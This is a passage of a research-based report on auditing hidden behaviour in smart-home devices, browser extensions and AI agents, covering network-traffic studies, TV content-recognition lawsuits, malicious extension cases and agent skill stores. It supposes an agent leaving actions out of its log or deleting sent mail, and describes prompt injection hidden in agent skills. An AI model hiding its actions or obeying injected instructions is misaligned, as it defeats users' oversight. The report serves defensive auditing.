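Encryption hides the contents of what a device sends, but not the destination, time, or size of each packet (a small unit of network traffic). Earlier attempts at interception had mostly failed and had made some devices malfunction. Ren and colleagues left the encryption in place and trained a classifier on packet sizes and the time between packets. For 30 of the 81 devices, the classifier reliably identified what the device was doing, with an F1 score above 0.75.

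Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one company other than their maker. This does not necessarily mean that data was widely shared, because most of these companies supplied computing services, and many makers rent servers from Amazon. The American devices contacted 98 such suppliers and only seven third parties, a group that includes advertising and tracking companies. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, although nobody had set up a Netflix account on any of them, and the researchers could not tell from the traffic why this happened.

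### Devices that are busy at night

Ren and colleagues used the idle nights to test for undisclosed activity. Nobody was in the room, so any traffic that looked like a response to a person needed an explanation. They divided each night's traffic into bursts and ran their most accurate classifiers on them.

Some of the results had innocent causes. Many devices seemed to be switching on repeatedly, but the network logs showed that they had lost their Wi-Fi connection and reconnected. Televisions seemed to be browsing their menus, probably because they were refreshing the list of programmes.

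Other results were harder to explain. In 28 hours, the classifier detected 1,845 bursts of traffic from a Zmodo doorbell, more than one a minute, that resembled what it sends when it detects movement. A Wansview camera produced 114 in Boston, and the same model produced 130 in London. Something in the laboratory, such as noise from another device, may have triggered the cameras, or the recording may have been intentional. The classifier also detected 256 apparent volume changes on an Amazon Echo Dot speaker while its traffic went through a connection to Britain. Nobody was there to change the volume, and the researchers never found the cause.

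The researchers had no independent record of what the devices were doing, so they couldn't rule out mistakes by the classifier. A burst that resembles a video upload is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the device uploaded video. The classifier could label between 21% and 69% of the bursts, depending on the laboratory and connection.

The researchers got firmer answers when they could reproduce the behaviour. For six months, 36 people used the Boston laboratory, which looked like a studio apartment, for everyday tasks such as storing food and doing laundry. When the classifier flagged something sensitive in this traffic, the researchers tried to trigger it themselves. They found that a Ring doorbell recorded video whenever someone moved in front of it. The setup app did not mention this, and it was disclosed only in the fine print of the privacy policy. To see the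 videos, the researchers would have had to pay a monthly fee. The Zmodo doorbell uploaded snapshots when someone walked past. Its documentation did not mention this, and the researchers could neither see the pictures nor turn the feature off.

### From the laboratory to people's homes

Laboratories can hold only so many devices, and researchers don't use them quite as families do. Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues (2019) therefore released IoT Inspector, a free program that people could run on their own computers. Within months, 4,322 users had installed it and contributed traffic from 44,956 devices.

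IoT Inspector needs no special router. Every two seconds, it sends messages that impersonate the router to the chosen device and the device to the router. Both then send their traffic through the user's computer. Attackers use the same technique, called ARP spoofing, to eavesdrop.

The program uploads the names and addresses of the servers a device contacts and the number of bytes it exchanges in each five-second period, but not the content of the traffic. It also tries to recognize phones and computers and leaves their traffic out, because otherwise one member of a household could easily use the program to monitor another.

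In the first few weeks of data, televisions from 14 of 19 makers contacted advertising and tracking services at about 350 web domains. No laboratory could have bought all those sets. But only a quarter of the volunteers recorded 2.8 hours of traffic or more, so the data set has few complete nights. It also relies on people to identify their devices correctly.

Most of this research took place in Europe and North America. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) covers 108 hours of traffic from 77 devices in China, across 38 brands. Only 0.25% of the traffic went abroad. Most of the devices depended on a few large companies, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent, which may therefore learn a lot about the homes they serve.

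A recorder between the home and the internet can also miss messages that devices send each other inside the home. Ren and colleagues ignored this traffic, but *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) later studied it. This traffic matters because a phone app can collect information from the local network and pass it on over its own connection.

### Televisions that identify what is on screen

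Many smart televisions use automatic content recognition (ACR), which works rather like an app that identifies songs. The television captures what is on the screen, reduces it to a short fingerprint, and sends that to a server that compares it with known programmes and advertisements. The company can then sell advertising based on what the household watches.

In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New Jersey's attorney general took action against Vizio, a television maker, for tracking what its customers watched without properly telling them. According to the FTC, Vizio's sets had sent back samples of the screen second by second since 2014, producing up to 100 billion data points a day. The company had also installed the tracking software remotely on older sets. The setting that controlled the tracking was called "Smart Interactivity" and was described as providing programme offers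 and suggestions, but it didn't provide them.

Recording network traffic could have revealed these transmissions, but not what Vizio did with the data afterwards. The FTC alleged that Vizio sold viewing histories and passed on internet addresses, which data companies matched to people or households. It said Vizio's contracts prohibited identifying anyone by name but allowed details such as age, income and marital status. Vizio responded that the case concerned only "aggregate" data for summary reports, Courthouse News reported.

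Vizio settled for $2.2 million. It agreed to ask for express consent, delete most of the data, and set up a privacy programme with an assessment every two years. The payment was small for a company that had sold more than 11 million connected televisions, and having to delete the data was probably the more serious penalty.

Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, tested whether newer sets do the same. They put a Samsung and an LG television behind a recording computer in Britain and repeated the tests in the United States. Each test lasted an hour and used the television in one way. The table gives the kilobytes exchanged with LG's ACR server and with the Samsung server that the researchers believe receives fingerprints, all in Britain:

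| Use of the television | LG | Samsung |
|---|---:|---:|
| Home page only | 264.7 | None |
| Broadcast channel through an aerial | 4,759.7 | 440.9 |
| Maker's own streaming channels | 262.8 | 8.5 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264.3 | 8.6 |
| Laptop or games console connected by cable | 4,296.5 | 204.8 |
| Video sent from a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi | 266.2 | 30.3 |

The LG set's figure on its home page is the baseline. Running Netflix barely changed it, so the set was probably not sending fingerprints of Netflix programmes, but a broadcast channel raised it eighteenfold. The cable result is the most surprising for owners, since someone who uses a television only as a screen for a laptop would hardly expect it to send data about the laptop. In the United States, both sets also sent heavy ACR traffic while playing their makers' own streaming channels.

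After the researchers opted out of advertising and tracking, which required changing six settings on the Samsung and eleven on the LG, the ACR traffic stopped completely. They saw no new ACR servers after opting out, but they identified these servers by looking for "acr" in their names, so they could have missed one with an unrelated name.

The timing of the network traffic would have been misleading by itself, because it shows when a device sends data, which can be long after the device collected it. The LG television sent data every 15 seconds and the Samsung every minute. According to the companies' own documents, the LG captures the screen every 10 milliseconds and the Samsung every 500, so the televisions evidently collect many captures and send them together.

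The 500-millisecond figure appears again in Texas's December 2025 lawsuits against TV makers. MLex's *Sony, Samsung, LG, other TV makers sued by Texas attorney general* (2025) names the defendants as Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL. According to TechSpot, Texas accuses them of capturing the screen and sending the information back without viewers' knowledge or consent. SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims* adds that the makers allegedly turned ACR on by default or used confusing setup screens to steer people into accepting it.

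These cases are mostly about consent, since the makers openly describe ACR to advertisers. Lon.TV's *Texas Files Suit Against Smart TV Makers Over Spying Features* reports that the state won an early order requiring Hisense to switch off ACR for Texans. Samsung settled in February. According to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026), the company will collect ACR data only with informed consent and add clear consent screens to its televisions.

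### Were the makers' own logs accurate?

Smart speakers give users a history they can check, which televisions generally don't. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) compared these histories with independent evidence as part of a study of speakers that activate by mistake, for instance when Siri interprets "I'm sorry" as "Hey Siri".

The researchers played 134 hours of television programmes to seven smart speakers and repeated the test up to 12 times. They used a camera to detect the lights that come on when a speaker wakes, and monitored the network to detect any audio the speakers sent. They then removed every case in which someone on television had said the wake word.

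The researchers found no evidence of constant recording. The speakers that most often woke by mistake did so about once every two and a half hours of dialogue. Most of these mistakes were short and did not recur reliably when the researchers played the same scene again. But a tenth of those by Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. Nearly every time a speaker lit up, it also sent audio to the company behind it.

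Amazon's and Google's histories matched the activations that the camera and the network recorder had detected. This is about as good a test as a user's log can get, because the camera and network records didn't come from the companies. Apple's HomePod and Harman Kardon's Invoke, which used Microsoft's assistant Cortana, gave users no way to see the recordings stored in the cloud, so owners had only the lights to tell them when the speakers had activated.

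A smart speaker's history can accurately show what the speaker recorded and still mislead people about what the company keeps. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon misled Alexa users in this way until mid-2019. When a user selected "delete recording", the play button and the transcript both disappeared from the history, but Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcript and continued to use such transcripts to improve its products.

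The complaint similarly alleges that Amazon kept copies of Alexa app users' location data in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. According to the complaint, Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, found it again in April 2019, and corrected it in September, but further deletion errors came to light as late as early 2022.

Users could not have discovered any of this at home, because the copies were on Amazon's computers and keeping a file there creates no traffic on the home network. The complaint relies on Amazon's internal findings, and the FTC had the power to demand information from the company. Like those Alexa users, someone who deletes a memory from a hosted agent today has little way to check whether the provider kept a copy.

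The case also concerned children's recordings, which Amazon kept indefinitely by default. It ended in an agreed court order that required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete inactive child profiles, according to the US Department of Justice. The FTC said the proposed order would also require Amazon to delete certain recordings and location data, and would bar it from training algorithms on them.

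### Ten Echo speakers with different owners

Alexa's voice history shows users what they said to the speaker, but not what Amazon concluded from it. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues investigated this in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022). They created ten fictional owners and gave each one an Echo speaker, an Amazon account and an internet address. Nine owners each had an interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each of these nine, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa skills (add-on apps) in the matching category and used a synthetic voice to speak the sample commands. For the tenth owner, the control, they installed no skills and played no commands.

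A small router recorded the speakers' traffic. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted a third party. Because Amazon relays most communication between users and skills, the traffic almost always went to Amazon, and the router could not record what happened to the data after that.

The researchers therefore looked for its effects. On many websites, advertisers bid for each advertising space in an automatic auction, and some of these auctions reveal the bids to the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about. For each owner, the researchers visited such sites while logged in to that owner's Amazon account. They made the visits from the same place and at the same time, and compared bids only for the same advertising spaces. If the owners with interests attracted higher bids than the control, it was probably because of what they had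 said to their speakers.

Installing the skills made no clear difference. After the owners had used them, the bids rose. These are the results for four of the nine owners and the control, with bids given as the price of a thousand views:

| Owner's interest | Median bid | Mean bid | Adjusted p-value against the control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Navigation and trip planning | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
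| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |
| None (control) | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |

The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine owners (adjusted p < 0.05). The paper's best-known figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the highest bids for the health owner with the control's average, and the overall difference for that owner was not significant.

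The trip planner is a more convincing case. That speaker contacted only Amazon, yet the median bid was more than three times the control's. The skills could hardly have sent the information to advertisers directly, so Amazon must have played some part. Amazon could have handed over what the owner said or used the information in its own advertising business, and the experiment can't distinguish between routes like these.

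Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon for the data it held on each owner. The files took about 12 days to arrive. They listed advertising interests for only three owners, and some were odd, such as electronics and DIY tools for the health enthusiast. When the researchers asked again, the files on advertising interests were missing for five owners, including the health enthusiast. A third request did not produce them either. Anyone using a legal right of access to audit an agent could run into the same problem.

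At the time, Amazon's privacy pages did not say that it used people's interactions with Alexa to target advertising. Amazon added this after the researchers made their findings public. The invented owners were simpler than real ones, since they never finished a conversation and told no other company anything about themselves. This simplicity allowed the researchers to attribute the higher bids to the speakers.

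### What carries over to personal agents

The router method requires no help from the maker, which makes it attractive for local agents. But like a recorder on the user's laptop, it reveals little about a hosted agent.

Even for local agents, comparing activity with idle periods is much less informative. A lamp can turn on, turn off and perhaps change colour, and it should do very little when nobody touches it. Thirty repetitions are enough to learn what traffic each action produces. A personal agent is supposed to be active while its user sleeps, and thirty heartbeats may involve thirty different combinations of emails, searches and calendar changes. Unusual traffic at 05:00 may therefore only mean that more mail has arrived.

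The destinations of an agent's traffic are also less informative. When Anna's agent emailed Tom Reed, it sent the message through her mail provider over an encrypted connection. If it had forwarded her bank statements to a stranger, it would have sent them the same way.

Ren and colleagues mention the Manufacturer Usage Description standard, which lets a maker declare how a device should behave on the network. The network can then block or report anything else. This suits a lamp that needs only two or three servers, and it could suit an agent that handles only mail and calendars. An agent that browses the web would need permission to contact almost any server.

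Measurements of agents will also go out of date sooner than measurements of smart-home devices. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), a survey of this research, warns that a software update can change how a device behaves, so researchers need to repeat their tests. A provider can replace an agent's model overnight, and the agent's own memory can change what it does from one run to the next. Two people with the same product may therefore have agents that behave quite differently, which is rare with simple devices such as lamps.

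Comparing invented owners should transfer better to agents, because it measures what happens to the data and works even when everything runs on the provider's computers. But agents vary more than speakers from one run to the next, so researchers would need many more runs to tell a real difference from chance.

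## How are browser extensions audited?

Browser extensions resemble personal agents more than televisions or speakers do, because they work inside their users' accounts. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or spell checking. Fass (2026), in *Browser Extension (In)Security*, counts about 200,000 extensions for Google's Chrome, with almost 2 billion active users.

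If Anna opens her mailbox in a browser, an extension with access to that page can read her email without knowing her password. It can also send the mail service requests that appear to come from her. Even an extension that only changes a page's colours needs enough access to copy the page's text. Extensions also update automatically, so the one she installed in January may do something different by June.

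Extensions are much easier to audit than hosted agents because they run on the user's computer, and anyone can download a copy from the store and test it. Researchers have therefore tested tens of thousands at a time.

### Reading the permissions and the code

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file listing the browser functions and websites it requests access to. An auditor can read it in minutes, but most requests are too broad to reveal much. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) examined 48,332 Chrome extensions and found that at least a quarter requested permission to run scripts on every ordinary web page. The researchers were surprised that harmful and suspicious extensions requested much the same permissions as harmless ones.

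One extension, Page Refresh, reloaded web pages at intervals and asked only for access to the browser's tabs. When a user visited any of 40 online shops, it redirected them through a link that credited somebody else with bringing in the customer. That person could then collect a commission on the sale.

The code reveals more than the manifest, but some of it may be missing. SimilarSites Pro, which had 1.8 million users, contained mostly readable code for its advertised job. It also downloaded a scrambled script from a web server, which replaced the advertisements on the pages people visited. Kapravelos and colleagues later saw several new versions of the script at the same address, so the extension's owner could change what it did without publishing an update that anyone might review. More than 3,000 of the extensions in the study loaded outside code while running.

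The researchers recommended that extensions contain all their own code. Google's current extension format, Manifest V3, requires this. The rule lets reviewers read more of the code, but a server can still send settings that switch on a dormant part of it.

### Pages that provoke a reaction

Some extensions do nothing unusual until they find a particular item on a page, such as a password field. To trigger them, Kapravelos and colleagues built "HoneyPages", which immediately create whatever item an extension looks for, and recorded what the extension did with it.

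The Hulk system also sent each extension simulated browser events, as if the user were visiting a million popular websites, while it recorded the extension's network traffic and changes to the page. Sending the events took less than ten seconds per extension on average.

Hulk classed 130 extensions as malicious. Among other things, 56 extensions prevented users from uninstalling them, 39 stole passwords from forms, and 23 contained code for recording keystrokes. It classed another 4,712 as suspicious, a weak label, because an extension could get it just by contacting a server that returned an error.

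Hulk also produced false positives. An extension called No Tab Left Behind, which had eight users, allowed only one open tab at a time. This stopped Hulk from opening the browser's extension settings, so Hulk flagged the extension as blocking its own removal.

HoneyPages miss extensions that wait for a certain date, run only in certain countries, or need the user to click something. They also can't satisfy an extension that finds a form and then checks whether it has the right properties. An extension could detect a HoneyPage by searching for an item that no real page would contain. The researchers suggested making HoneyPages supply items only some of the time, based on how often those items appear on real websites.

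### Traffic that grows with the browsing history

An auditor can sometimes detect that an extension is leaking data without reading what it sends. *Ex-Ray* (Weissbacher, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) gave extensions browsing histories of different lengths and measured how much data each extension sent. An extension that sends more data whenever the history is longer is probably sending the history.

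One study tested 10,691 extensions and flagged 212, of which 28 were false alarms. The false alarms were a small share of all the extensions tested but 13% of those flagged, so a person still has to check the results.

A researcher or group writing as qcontinuum, in *Spying Chrome Extensions*, used the same idea in a scan from around January 2026. The scan visited increasingly long web addresses and fitted a straight line to the traffic going to each server:

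bytes sent = R × length of the addresses + b

Here b is the traffic the extension sends regardless of the address, and R is how much the traffic grows for each extra byte of address. The scan measured the addresses after compression. Suppose the scan visits addresses totalling 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 bytes, and the extension sends 1,300, 2,300 and 4,300 bytes. Then b is 300 and R is 1, which suggests that the extension sends every address in full.

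qcontinuum treated an R of 1 or more as a definite leak. Values between 0.1 and 1 led to more tests and a manual review. The scan took 930 days of processor time and found 287 leaking extensions with about 37.4 million installations. One of them was Stylish, which changes the appearance of websites. It encrypted its data so that qcontinuum could not fully read it, but the encrypted message still grew with the address.

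Growing traffic shows that an extension sends addresses, but not why. A security extension may send each address to a server to check whether the site is dangerous, and qcontinuum acknowledges that some of the 287 extensions may be harmless. The method would also miss an extension that sent a short code of fixed length for each site, or one that saved its data to send later, since the average scan lasted only ten minutes.

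### Following marked data through the program

In data-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, researchers modify the browser to put a hidden mark on sensitive data. When the extension copies, shortens or encodes the data, the browser copies the mark too. If marked data reaches an exit, such as a network request, the browser records where it came from and how it got there. Scrambling the data before sending it isn't enough to avoid this tracking.

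Chen and Kapravelos (2018), in *Mystique*, applied this method to 178,893 Chrome extensions and flagged 3,868 of them, about 2%, for possible leaks. Their system marked data such as web addresses and passwords, but not the ordinary text on a page. They built it on a 2016 browser version, and by August 2023 it could not run 59% of the extensions in Chrome's store.

Xie, Kasi Murali and colleagues (2024) therefore built Arcanum, a new system that can also mark chosen parts of a page. They set up test accounts on seven sites, including Gmail, Facebook and PayPal, filled them with invented personal data, and recorded a page from each. They then ran 113,099 extensions on the recorded pages, for 60 seconds per page.

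Of these extensions, 3,028 sent or stored sensitive data. Usually this was the page's web address or domain name, but 202 took content from the page itself. Of those 202, 46 took the text of emails and 49 took payment card details, such as the last four digits and expiry date. The number of people affected is uncertain, because someone with several of these extensions is counted once for each.

One of the 202 was DetectGPT, which offered to detect text written by AI and had more than 10,000 users. It sent all the marked data from all seven sites to a third party, although its privacy policy said it did not collect user data.

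The researchers checked 100 flagged extensions by hand. In four cases, the marked data had influenced what the extension sent, but the message no longer clearly contained anything sensitive. They also compared 40 extensions with their store descriptions. Only eight descriptions made the automatic collection clear, and 17 contradicted it, for instance with a claim that the extension acted only when the user clicked a button.

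Xie and colleagues never clicked on anything during the tests, so their system missed data collection that starts with a click. The tests also covered only seven pages, so an extension that copied data only from a particular bank's website would have passed.

### What the stores missed

Browser stores review extensions before publishing them. Nayak, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Security Analysis of Sensitive Data Access by Browser Extensions*, tested this by submitting an extension that could steal sensitive information, and it passed the Chrome Web Store's review. A single extension can't show how often the review fails, but several real cases got through as well:

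| Case | Harmful behaviour began | Public report | Found by | Users or installations |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| DataSpii, 8 extensions | Unknown, by early 2019 at the latest | July 2019 | Sam Jadali, an independent researcher | About 4 million |
| ShadyPanda, 5 extensions including Clean Master | Mid-2024 | December 2025 | Koi, a security company | 300,000 |
| Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions | July 2025 | December 2025 | Koi | Over 8 million |
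| GhostPoster, 17 extensions | Unknown, some active since 2020 | January 2026 | Koi and LayerX, another security company | Over 840,000 |

In *DataSpii*, Jadali caught two extensions that delayed their data collection. On 5 February 2019, he installed Hover Zoom on a clean virtual machine and began recording its traffic. The extension sent no browsing data, even after an automatic update ten days later. On 1 March, 24 days after installation, it updated again and within seconds downloaded a set of instructions. From then on, it sent the addresses of the pages he visited to a server whose name did not appear in the extension's original code. The other extension, SpeakIt!, followed the same pattern, and six repetitions of the experiment gave the same result.

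Most of the large studies would have missed a delay like Hover Zoom's. Xie and colleagues tested each extension on a freshly installed browser for a minute per page, and qcontinuum's scans averaged ten minutes, so their counts of leaking extensions are probably too low. To catch such a delay, an auditor has to leave the extension installed for weeks, let it update, and keep recording.

Jadali also traced where the data went. He visited pages on his own website that had unique addresses, a simple kind of canary. Within an hour, one of the addresses appeared in an online service that sold browsing data. Consumer Reports identifies the service as Nacho Analytics. Within five hours, an outside computer had visited the page.

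According to Sophos, Google removed the extensions from its store a day after the press covered the report, and disabled them on users' computers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had dealt with the one in its store in February. One extension that Jadali had reported lost its normal features when a browser maker remotely disabled it, but it kept sending his browsing data until he removed it.

The group known as ShadyPanda waited much longer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, its five extensions behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download new code every hour, record the websites people visited and send the history away. Koi reported this about a year and a half later. Even a careful review in 2018 would have found nothing malicious.

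Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that the same publisher had another five extensions, with about 4 million users, in the store for Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious from the Edge store. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that GhostPoster's creators hid their code inside images such as logos. A reviewer who read only the program files could easily have missed it.

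Urban VPN Proxy had passed a stricter check. It had Google's "Featured" badge, which requires a review by the store's staff. A VPN routes a user's internet traffic through another company's server, and people often install one for privacy. According to Koi, an update to the extension on 9 July 2025 added code that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants. The code intercepted each prompt and reply as it passed between the page and the assistant's server.

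The extension collected conversations even when the VPN was off. It could also warn users before they shared personal data with a chatbot, but turning these warnings off did not stop the collection. Users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

The company behind Urban VPN Proxy disclosed some of this in its privacy policy, which said that it collected AI prompts and outputs and shared the prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The setup screen also mentioned AI chats, but it presented the monitoring as protection, and people who had installed the extension before July never saw that version. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes such collection as technically disclosed but far outside what users expect. An auditor who compared the extension only with its privacy policy might have found no contradiction.

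Koi sells tools for detecting harmful extensions, so it benefits from publicizing cases like these. But it published the extensions' identifiers, the version that introduced the data collection and the servers that received it, so others can check its findings. These cases don't show how many harmful extensions the stores stop, because extensions rejected in review are rarely reported.

### AI assistants as browser extensions

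The Urban VPN extension spied on people's conversations with AI assistants. Some AI assistants are themselves extensions, which can summarize a page, answer questions about it or fill in a form. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria et al., 2025) audited ten of the most popular of these assistants for tracking and profiling.

The researchers browsed the web, asked the assistants questions, and recorded the assistants' network traffic. Most of the assistants relied on models running on a company's servers, so they had to send page content there to answer a question. But some contacted their servers without a request from the user. The assistants often sent the full contents of a page, and sometimes what the user had typed into a form, even on pages with health information or social security numbers. Some assistants also shared users' prompts and identifiers with outside tracking services such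 as Google Analytics.

Vekaria and colleagues tested what the assistants inferred from this data by giving them clues about an invented user and then asking questions whose answers could reveal a profile. Several assistants inferred things such as the user's age, gender, income and interests, and used them to personalize answers on unrelated pages. This resembles the experiment with ten Echo owners, but an assistant's answers are more direct evidence of profiling than advertising bids.

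On a hosted agent, the same test could reveal that a profile exists, but failing to find one would prove little. The agent may have stored a fact that the questions didn't bring out, or the provider may use the profile only for advertising.

### Stores for agent add-ons

ClawHub, the main public store for OpenClaw skills, had similar problems within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. In February 2026, Koi reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then in the store and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Many looked like useful tools but included instructions for the user to install another program, which was malware.

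Later that month, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would scan every skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malicious software. The scan includes a language model that examines what each skill's code and instructions do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills every day.

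Daily rescans can catch a harmful update to a skill, or a threat that VirusTotal has only just begun to detect. They are less useful against a skill that tells the agent to read its latest instructions from a web page. The page's owner can change those instructions without changing the skill, as the owner of SimilarSites Pro's script could. Skills also contain plain-language instructions, which may have no suspicious code to detect. "Send a copy of each invoice to the accounts address" could be a legitimate bookkeeping step or theft, depending on whose address it is. OpenClaw warned that a cleverly hidden prompt injection could pass the scan.

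A skill's permissions, like an extension's, are a poor guide to its purpose. A skill for sorting invoices needs to read email, and if it runs with all the agent's permissions, it may be able to send email too. A store could require each skill to declare the tools and recipients it needs, and the agent's software could block everything else. This would limit the damage, but an invoice skill could still misuse its legitimate access to invoices.

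Data-flow tracking is hard to apply once a language model is involved. In a browser, an extension's code copies or transforms particular pieces of data, and a tracker can carry their marks along. When Anna's agent reads twelve emails, any of them could influence every word it writes afterwards. To avoid missing any influence, a tracker would have to put all twelve marks on the agent's message to Tom Reed, and an auditor would learn little more from them than from the log's list of emails the agent had read. A tracker could instead look only for copied passages, but it would miss paraphrases.

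Provocation should transfer better to agent skills. A store could install each skill on a test agent with an invented mailbox, calendar and contacts, leave it running for a month with updates on, and record every tool call and network connection. It would need several test agents for each skill, because the same model can respond differently to the same email. This would cost far more than scanning a file, so a store might test only the most popular skills this way and repeat the test after major updates.

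## How could an undisclosed action be detected?

A month of tests on an invented mailbox can show how an add-on tends to behave, but not what Anna's own agent did last Tuesday night. If the agent left an action out of its messages, and perhaps out of the log as well, the evidence has to come from the services the agent used, the files and memories it changed, or the network.

### Checking the log against other records

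Accountants look for missing transactions by comparing a company's books with its bank statements, a process called reconciliation. A user can likewise compare their agent's log with records kept by the services it uses, such as sent mail, a calendar's change history, bank statements or a code repository's history. An action that appears in only the log or only the services' records needs an explanation.

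Suppose she does this for Tuesday's 05:00 run:

| Time | Agent's log | Service's record |
|---|---|---|
| 05:01 | Sent email to Priya Shah | Email to Priya Shah |
| 05:03 | Ran the script `sort_invoices.py` | None expected |
| 05:04 | Nothing | Email to Larkfield Accounts, one attachment |
| 05:06 | Moved dentist's appointment to Friday | Appointment moved to Friday |

The email at 05:04 has no log entry. Anna may have scheduled it the evening before, a forwarding rule may have sent it, or somebody with her password may have sent it. The script may also have sent it, since the log records the command that started the script but not what the script did. Anna finds that the attachment is one of the invoices the script was sorting, that her account's sign-in history shows no unfamiliar device, and that the script contains a line for sending mail. The script almost certainly sent the email. She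 still has to decide whether this was a problem, which depends on whether Larkfield is her bookkeeper or a stranger.

Mismatches also occur when nothing has bypassed the log. If the connection drops while the agent is paying a €60 bill, the agent may not receive a confirmation and may pay again. The log then has one failed payment and one successful one, while the bank statement has two payments. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, includes tasks with this kind of ambiguous reply. The agent sees the same history whether or not its first attempt worked, so only the service's own record can show what happened. Without checking that record, the agent may repeat an action that succeeded or abandon one that failed.

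Reconciliation works for both hosted and local agents, because the services keep their records either way. A user whose hosted agent offers no list of tool calls can still check the night's sent mail for messages they don't recognize. Checking one night's mail by hand takes a few minutes, but checking a month's needs a program that matches entries by recipient, time and, ideally, the identifier the service returned.

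The method usually fails to detect reading, because personal mail services rarely tell users which messages a connected program opened. It also can't detect a false entry in the agent's memory, because no outside party has a record of it. The records also vary in reliability. Anna's agent can't edit her bank statement, but it can remove messages from her Sent folder if it has permission to delete mail.

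### Telling the agent from its user

The email was easy to notice because it was sent at 05:04, while Anna was asleep. If the agent had sent it at two in the afternoon, she might have wondered whether she had sent it herself. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's login, every later log attributes the action to that person. If the agent is hosted, the sign-in history may contain an address in the provider's data centre, but a local agent connects from Anna's own computer and internet connection.

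A separate identity for the agent solves much of this problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person who gave permission and the agent that is using it. One common format, the JSON Web Token, has a field for this called `act`, short for actor:

```
{
  "sub": "anna",
  "act": { "sub": "anna-assistant" }
}
```

A mail service that received this token could record that `anna-assistant` had sent the message on Anna's behalf. In the mismatch example, Anna would have known immediately from that record that the email was sent using her agent's access, not from her phone.

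Organizations that use Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can already filter its sign-in logs to show only sign-ins by agents. Because some agents sign in with a user's permissions and others with their own, their entries can be spread across four kinds of log. Even among organizations, good attribution seems uncommon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

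Consumers can partly separate an agent's activity from their own by giving it its own accounts. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that Meta's Muse can have its own email address, so users can pass it particular messages without giving it access to their whole inbox. If the agent has no other access to mail, the user has a complete list of the messages it could have read. Reconciliation would also be much simpler if the agent sent mail from its own address, because every message from that address would be the agent's.

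On the web, agents can identify themselves by signing their requests cryptographically. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which act for individual users and whose signatures Cloudflare checks for the websites it serves. Such systems are voluntary and still developing. A May draft published through the IETF (2026) describes the existing ways for agents to identify themselves as inconsistent. For example, some agents put a name in the request, while others rely on published lists of internet addresses.

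If an agent provides no signature, a website can try to recognize it by its technical details and behaviour, which is called fingerprinting. Leon Staufer, one of the AI Agent Index's researchers, told the University of Cambridge that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and scraping bots apart. Three studies from 2026 suggest that operators could do so if they collected more information.

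For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The browsers' technical details were of limited use because several agents shared them. The agents' behaviour was much more distinctive. Some pasted text where a person would type, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

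Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used a classifier that combined behaviour with the timing and format of web requests. It distinguished between six agents, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that network, request and browser details were enough, without behavioural data, to distinguish six agents from people and from each other, including agents that ran on a user's own machine.

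These were controlled tests with a handful of agents, and accuracy would probably fall on a busy shopping site where new versions appear every week. Fingerprinting also identifies the type of agent, not its owner. Still, if Anna doesn't remember an order, a shop's record that the buyer behaved like a known agent would suggest that she hadn't placed it herself. The shop would have to keep that record and agree to share it with her. An agent that orders through a direct connection to the shop's systems produces no mouse movements to fingerprint, so the shop would need to identify it by its credentials.

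### Comparing the state before and after a run

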